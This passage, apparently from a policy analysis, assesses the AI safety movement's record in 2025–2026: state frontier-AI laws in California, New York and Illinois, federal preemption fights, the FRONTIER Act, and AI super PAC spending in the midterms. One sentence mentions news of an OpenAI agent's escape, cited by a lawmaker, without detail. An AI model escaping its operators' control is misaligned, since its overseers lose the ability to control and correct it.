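For a developer that had spent $2 billion training its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

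Governor Hochul made only some of these cuts. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits and employee protections to the 2026 amendments, but the bill had lost both before the legislature voted. Hochul's changes removed the deployment ban and cut the fines by 90%. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that she proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied her.

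Her version is stronger in one respect, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers fund the office and may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. SB 1047 also provided for a new regulator, but SB 53 does not. This fits another of Revanur's arguments, that the early laws matter more for giving capable states the means to act quickly later than for the safety plans they require.

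Encode counts the RAISE Act among its victories, but the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, did not name Encode when it praised the parents who "spoke up" and the bill's two sponsors. The group had helped to organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents the week before she signed the bill. Groups tend to credit their own allies, so neither account is good evidence of who mattered most. Both accounts also concern only the signing, and although campaigners may have helped to prevent a veto, the bill still lost its deployment ban.

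### California's law as a model for other states

Hochul's amendments brought New York's bill close to California's SB 53, in places word for word. California's law at least partly limited how strong New York's could be, because it gave Hochul, who wanted a weaker bill, a respectable standard to adopt instead. Advocates often describe such early laws as a minimum that other states can build on. Without SB 53, Hochul might have demanded bigger cuts or refused to sign, so its net effect on New York is unclear.

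Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely copies the other two laws and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. It passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports, and became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The company must then publish a redacted report.

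An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company has published what it must and kept its own promises, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Auditors under California's SB 1047 would have applied a stricter test, checking compliance with a duty to take reasonable care and a ban on releasing models that were too risky. Even so, an audit requirement had failed in both New York and California before Illinois passed one, which strengthens the case that one state's law makes the next state's easier to pass.

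The three laws also have effects well beyond their own states. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers rarely build a separate frontier model for each state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard. Congress or the courts could end that standard, which is why preemption matters so much to both sides.

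### How well AI laws last

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is stricter than any of the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to the movement's fourth rung, a power to block.

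Advocates had some part in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no such rules, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pressed for them before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would surely have raised the subject anyway. The movement's influence is easier to see in the details. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice that tells developers how to comply.

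In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left in place the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties are the part of the Act closest to the movement's concerns, and they have held up better than the rest. One likely reason is that they burden only a few large developers, most of which had agreed to follow the code, while the high-risk rules affect companies throughout the economy.

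Colorado also changed an AI law before it took effect. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it in May. The act was about discrimination and was not the AI safety movement's law, but it shows how vulnerable a law is between being signed and taking effect, when companies can already see the costs and nobody has yet benefited. The RAISE Act lost its deployment ban during the same period. For the Illinois audit clause, that period is even longer, at almost 18 months.

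Governors don't always veto AI bills when industry asks them to. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat kept an AI bill from a House vote in 2024. In 2026, industry groups asked him to veto another AI bill, SB 5, but it became law. Company opposition therefore can't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, since governors in different states and years have responded differently to such opposition.

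### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

ARI's claim to a federal success rests largely on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law that covers sexual deepfakes and real intimate images and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. ARI says it brought together more than two dozen organisations to support the bill, arranged for legal scholars to defend its constitutionality, gathered thousands of voters' signatures and coordinated hundreds of calls to legislators.

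ARI got the outcome it wanted, but these activities probably had little effect on it. The bill had sponsors in both parties and the support of Melania Trump and several large technology companies, and it passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

The Act fairly counts as a success for ARI, which wanted the law and may have gained some goodwill in Congress that it could use later. But the Act does nothing about catastrophic risk and advances none of the movement's six demands, so counting it as a success for the whole movement would overstate the federal record.

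### What developers must do now

As of December 2026, a large developer that trains a frontier model and offers it in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish staff in safety roles for reporting serious dangers. If it sells in Europe, it must also comply with the AI Act.

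From 1 January 2027, a developer must also be registered in New York, where the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. Illinois will require its own disclosure statement from the same day, and a safety framework and audits a year later. None of the three states will require a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model, or forbid it to release one it knows is unreasonably dangerous.

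There is little enforcement to judge. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known after eleven months, and outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are complying or the state isn't paying attention. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them, which will be anonymous and aggregated, isn't due until January 2027.

New York is still setting up the bodies that will oversee and enforce its RAISE Act. In September it announced the first full-time employee of its oversight office, Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. The office has since opened a registration portal, and a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University will help to review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce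 the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Its first test may be whether every company that has to register does so by New Year's Day.

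## Stopping federal limits on state AI laws

Republican leaders and the White House have wanted Congress to override state AI laws since the spring of 2025, but as of December 2026 it had not done so. California, New York and Illinois therefore still have their frontier AI laws. This is the AI safety movement's best claim to defensive success, but some of its powerful allies may have mattered more.

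### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of AI rules. Sacks believes a patchwork of state regimes threatens "to stifle innovation and jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) quotes Amy Bos of the industry group NetChoice telling reporters that "AI doesn’t stop at state borders and AI policies shouldn’t either".

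Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the more concrete example of state online safety laws, which can require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his view that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, and that the real question is "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

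The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three states' frontier laws are so similar. A better argument for federal rules comes from inside the safety movement. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that only the federal government has the expertise and legal authority to regulate frontier AI well. Under Illinois's law, for example, companies will pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient unless a regulator sets standards for them, and the law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to do that.

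### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Few people had noticed the provision. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the moratorium.

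A bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. The tactic backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the entire $42 billion programme, not just of the $500 million in new money.

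Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican critic. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Bullock works, wrote an analysis showing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were reportedly also calling her office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted to do so early on 1 July.

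The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. Even Cruz voted for removal, and the one senator who didn't, Thom Tillis, was opposing every amendment on principle, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Neil Chilson, who supports preemption, says the vote let the losing side save face. Republicans held 53 seats, so removing the provision depended on whether four of them would join the Democrats. Woolf names three Republican rebels besides Blackburn: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If there were no others, Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome.

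### Who can claim the credit

The coalition against the moratorium had at least six parts, and the evidence about what each of them contributed is uneven.

- Conservatives. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Trump never took a specific public position, Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported. The calls to Blackburn's office came at the right moment to matter, although the story about Trump is Davis's own.
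- State officials. Seventeen governors signed a Republican letter against the moratorium, which made it easier for Republican senators to defy their leaders. There is less evidence that it moved any particular senator.
- Child-safety groups. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition campaign against the moratorium. Blackburn had made child safety a condition of her support, so the issue clearly mattered, whether or not the petition did.
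- Artists. Blackburn also wanted to keep Tennessee's protections for performers. As with child safety, that shows the importance of the issue more than of any group's lobbying.
- Unions. The Teamsters opposed the moratorium, as did the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Unions probably had little influence on the Republicans whose votes were in doubt.
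- AI safety groups. ARI helped to organise a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and to gather 25,000 petitions, according to its spokesman, MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. These figures measure effort. LawAI's analysis is better evidence of influence, because it undermined the specific deal that Blackburn then abandoned.

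People on both sides agree that fear of catastrophe didn't defeat the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the idea, told AP that animosity toward Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". Mowshowitz, who was glad that the moratorium failed, concluded that the decisive opposition had essentially nothing to do with the risks he worries about most. Transformer gives safety groups a lot of credit but calls the result a victory for anti-tech groups, and says a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

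If the safety groups had stayed out, most of the governors, conservatives and parents' groups would have objected anyway, for their own reasons. The safety groups' absence would probably have mattered on the last weekend. Blackburn had accepted a five-year moratorium that spared the laws she cared about. It would have been especially bad for the safety movement because it had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. Without LawAI's analysis, she might have kept to the deal, and the moratorium might well have survived. But Bannon and Davis might also have changed her mind on their own.

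The safety groups therefore probably made the moratorium's defeat more likely, but nobody can show that it would have passed without them. Even a modest increase in the odds of defeat mattered a great deal, because governors signed all three states' frontier laws later. Had the moratorium been in force, Newsom would have had to risk California's broadband money to sign SB 53.

### Trump tries again

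In November 2025 Trump called on Republicans to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Within weeks the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to the same broad coalition and argues that the industry overreached by again offering no serious federal rules in exchange.

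This second defeat is harder to attribute to luck. Trump had stayed out of the summer fight, but this time he publicly backed the ban, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* reported. It still failed, without a last-minute reversal like Blackburn's. Republican resistance evidently extended beyond one senator, so the coalition against the ban could probably have won even if it had lost any one member.

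On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous, and made states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. But a president can't override a state law by order. The task force started work in January, but the Commerce Department's list was stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

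On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even though Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

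The administration has had some success against state AI laws without a federal statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI act, and legislators replaced it before any court had ruled. So defeating preemption in Congress hasn't fully protected state laws, but federal opposition doesn't always work either. Illinois passed its law anyway, and Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

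The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. Blackburn had by then proposed her own bill, which combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservatives, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that House leaders were considering attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. Either plan could have satisfied some of the safety movement's allies while giving up the frontier laws. The movement's influence in the coalition is limited because Blackburn,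 the senator who did most to defeat the moratorium, has twice been willing to give up these laws, which matter most to people worried about catastrophe.

### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

Thierer summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing". On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that paired preemption with federal rules. Under their Great American AI Act, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. The limit on states and the main federal duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI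 Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The draft overrode any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and how much the states would lose depended on how courts read that phrase. Bullock expects courts to look more at what a law does than at how it is worded. He cites a Supreme Court case that struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Only the federal government may regulate how slaughterhouses operate, and the court found that the ban did so in practice. Similarly, a state's child-safety rules for chatbots could be overridden if a company could obey them only by changing how it trains its model.

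This wide reach kept the coalition together. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked Congress to reject the draft. A separate letter was signed by 203 state lawmakers, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's district. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Some conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

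Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend, for 90 days at a time, the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has this power, and granting it would take federal law up to the movement's fourth rung.

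Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They’re Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to set up. He also pointed out that, unlike the draft, the new bill set no end date for preemption.

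On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that switched the bill to floor preemption, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan hasn't released the full text.

In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Separate talks in the Senate stalled that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Keith reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any federal law would be.

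### Whether blocking was a mistake

Leicht thinks the movement handled the June draft badly. In *The Flood* he argues that the draft would have applied the most ambitious state rules nationwide, made them easier to enforce and funded the federal AI testing centre. Safety advocates might still have rejected it, but he expected them to find the choice difficult. Instead, ARI's advertisements ignored the safety provisions, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

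Leicht gives two reasons for this. Advocates believed they could refuse any deal and get better terms later. They had also built an alliance to defeat the moratorium, and because most of its members would never trade state powers for rules on frontier models, it could block bills but couldn't easily negotiate over them.

He concedes that the draft was almost certain to fail anyway. He worries mainly about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the movement's allies on, say, privacy or copyright. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that politician may expect any compromise to bring "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

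One reply is that the deal would have given up too much. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. Bullock thought the important loss would have been the stronger laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. But if dangerous systems are only a few years away, the federal government also needs to start hiring experts and writing rules now, and refusing a deal delays that.

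Critics also called the federal rules weak. This is the least convincing reply, because the draft was stronger than the state laws it would have replaced. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards, whereas California has no way to make xAI publish more than a bare-bones safety framework. The draft did have gaps, since it protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law and didn't clearly require a developer to fix what an auditor found.

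The best reply is that the terms improved. Critics had asked for a narrower preemption clause, and Trahan's office says it narrowed the clause after seven weeks of feedback. In their June letter, more than 130 groups urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor", according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026), and five months later Trahan proposed one. Other events also helped. The FRONTIER Act appeared in the same week as news of the OpenAI agent's escape, which Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan proposed the floor only after an election that strengthened her position. The escape may explain the bill's tougher safety provisions, but it gave the sponsors no obvious reason to leave more power with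 the states, so the critics probably deserve much of the credit for July's narrower clause.

The July bill also weakens Leicht's claim about the coalition. Encode had campaigned against the draft, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the new bill "meaningfully better", and Leicht thought it "worth going for". The safety groups could evidently move toward a deal even if their allies didn't follow. The advertisements didn't scare Trahan away from the subject either, since she moved closer to her critics. They may have deterred other politicians from getting involved, but that would be harder to detect.

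By Leicht's own account, refusing the June draft did the movement little direct harm. Refusing later offers could do more. The November version gives advocates the floor they asked for, but its Republican co-author hasn't endorsed it, and the president, who would have to sign it, has spent a year trying to remove the state laws it would protect.

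## Elections and campaign spending

Two rival networks of AI donors spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, and both claimed success. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state ones, spent at least $54 million. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, and two races were still uncalled. One of those two candidates, the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost in Mississippi on 11 November by about half a percentage point, according to Associated Press' *Why AP called the Mississippi Senate race for Scott Colom*, so the group's final total is 41 or 42.

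Public First's win rate was 59 percent, and Leading the Future's was at least 85 percent. Neither figure is much use for judging who gained influence over AI policy.

### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Their advertisements mostly left out crypto and focused on whatever would move voters. Doug Calidas of ARI told the newspaper that politicians in both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that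 model".

The two groups use the same method and share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two funders, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

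Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and it tells each party's voters what they want to hear. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One of the network's ads promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such help may feel grateful to the donors, but the voters haven't endorsed any position on AI.

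Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, which Brad Carson called "the forcing function". Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some safeguards, especially for children, and they differ most over preemption.

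Spending totals depend on what is counted. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the writer Molly White's tracker put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is well below the two networks' combined figure of $117 million, perhaps because they also spent money outside congressional races. A Politico investigation, summarised in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), found $44.4 million in spending by groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million by the industry's side. On either comparison the pro-regulation side spent more, so a lack of campaign money doesn't explain its losses in these elections.

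### What a win rate measures

| Donor or group | Election | Candidates or races won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 2024 | 52 of 61 | 85% |
| Leading the Future | 2026 | 41 or 42 of 48 | 85% or 88% |
| Public First | 2026 | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Elon Musk | 2026 | 2 of 40 | 5% |

Fairshake and Leading the Future had almost identical records, but Fairshake came to be feared while Leading the Future drew headlines about failure, because they won different kinds of races. Fairshake's 52 wins included three Senate and nine House battlegrounds. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and lost most of the competitive races it entered. It spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

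Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of Leading the Future's candidates were certain to win and the other eight each had a one-in-eight chance. They would win 41 seats on average without any outside help. Suppose also that Public First's 17 candidates would have won eight seats without its support. Public First would then have added two members to Congress, while Leading the Future, despite its far better win rate, would have added none. Nobody has published the real odds, and they could just as easily show that Leading the Future added more.

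Looking only at close races would give a better measure of a group's effectiveness, but in 2026 the results of those races mostly reflected which party a group had backed, not how skilled its staff were. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). The main super PAC for Senate Republicans had 3 percent of its general-election money on the winning side, compared with 100 percent for its Democratic counterpart, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026).

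Public First's own record changed for the same reason. By July, Alex Bores of New York was the only one of its candidates who had lost a primary. Several of its Republican candidates then lost in November. These losses made an excellent record look mediocre, but they were not new evidence about the group's influence.

The wave also makes it hard to learn much from the South Carolina race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million there on Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Carson took this as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and Mississippi, so Graham could have lost even without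 the nickname.

### Primaries

Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because a national swing between the parties doesn't decide them. They also received most of the money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) shows from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

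Public First's best case for having changed a result is the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. It spent $1.6 million on her, and on primary night she led by a little more than 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It is easy to believe that the money moved some 500 voters from her opponent to her, which would be enough to account for the lead. It is less clear that this changed AI policy, since her opponent was a progressive who might have supported regulation too.

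Leading the Future's best example of success is probably Gober, who won the nomination for an open seat in a crowded field. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the group's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing one ad for him and paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. In the Illinois primaries, by contrast, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

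By July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 28 primaries. This isn't evidence that the group's money decided those races, because a group can back favourites in a primary as easily as in a general election. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes a New York Times finding that the big AI groups had "ingratiated themselves with front-runners" likely to hold power in the next Congress. That may be a sensible way to buy access.

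### The Bores race

The primary in New York's 12th district, a wealthy and safely Democratic part of Manhattan, was the only race in which both networks fought hard over a candidate known for AI safety. That candidate, Bores, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. He campaigned for independent testing of frontier models and for contingency plans that might include a kill switch, and later proposed taxing AI to pay people who lost their jobs to it.

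Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Its ads hardly mentioned any of this. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration enforcement agency ICE, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors. Bores answered that he had left the company because of its work with ICE.

On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35, with most of the votes counted. Transformer reported who had paid for what.

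| Source of money | Amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | At least $10 million | For Lasher |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First's network | More than $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the safety movement | $2.5 million | For Bores |
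| Employees of AI companies, giving directly to the campaign | More than $450,000 | For Bores |

Public First spent $15 million on the race, according to a later count by NDTV Profit. That was almost a quarter of its total midterm spending.

Bores was the underdog from the start, although the industry's supporters can say that they targeted a prominent regulator and beat him. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Hochul both endorsed Lasher, who was Nadler's protégé and had been Hochul's policy director. The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote.

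The winner, Lasher, was not an ally of the industry either. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result in its statement.

Bores lost, and because the attack, the publicity and the counter-spending all happened together, nobody can say how he would have done without them. Safety advocates say the attack backfired by making him famous. His rising odds and the money that came in to defend him are consistent with that account. Bores told Pluribus News that the result had brought a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

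The effect of the money spent for Bores is just as hard to judge. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, and every poll in May had the gap at four points or less. Much of the spending for him came near the end and produced no visible gain, since he finished four points behind, but it may have kept him from falling further back. The claim that safety groups outspent the industry two to one and lost anyway omits Bloomberg's money, which made the two sides roughly equal.

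Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Public First's side wanted to show it could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion", according to Fortune (2026). It failed to do that in June. Kovacevich also thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

### What the winners believe

Public First helped elect two such champions in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will both enter the House in January. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A legislator who has written a frontier AI law and fought for it twice is worth more to the movement than several who only give the right answers on a questionnaire. But both men held these views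 long before Public First existed, so its influence depends on whether they would have lost without it.

It is also hard to tell whether the industry's money changed the positions of the candidates it supported. Leading the Future backed Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, after he told a local newspaper in March that he supported preemption. Donors often support people who already agree with them. Better evidence of influence would be a politician who changed position after receiving the money, or who voted differently from similar colleagues who received none.

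The clearest change so far went against the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out for state AI regulations that its funders oppose. NDTV Profit also lists McAdams, one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, as a doubtful investment because he called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". This is weaker evidence of a break with the donors, since Leading the Future says it wants federal guardrails too. The test will be whether he votes to override state laws. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, seems closer to what the donors wanted, as he stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

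### Whether the money frightens legislators

Winning seats may not have been the super PACs' main aim. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White saying that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were "sending a message to other candidates". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project likewise thinks Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. Counting the races it won and lost can't show whether it succeeded in intimidating them.

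This works only if other politicians believe the attack caused the defeat and are more afraid of the next attack than of the voters.

Leicht doubted the first of these in *Failing the Future*, two months before the primary. He argued that a group that wants a climate of fear can't let its results remain "an endlessly contested open question". He thought politicians might come to see a fight with the industry as a quick way to get free media coverage and money from safety donors. He also warned that safety advocates had "a vested interest in exaggerating" the industry's troubles, and that Bores might well lose.

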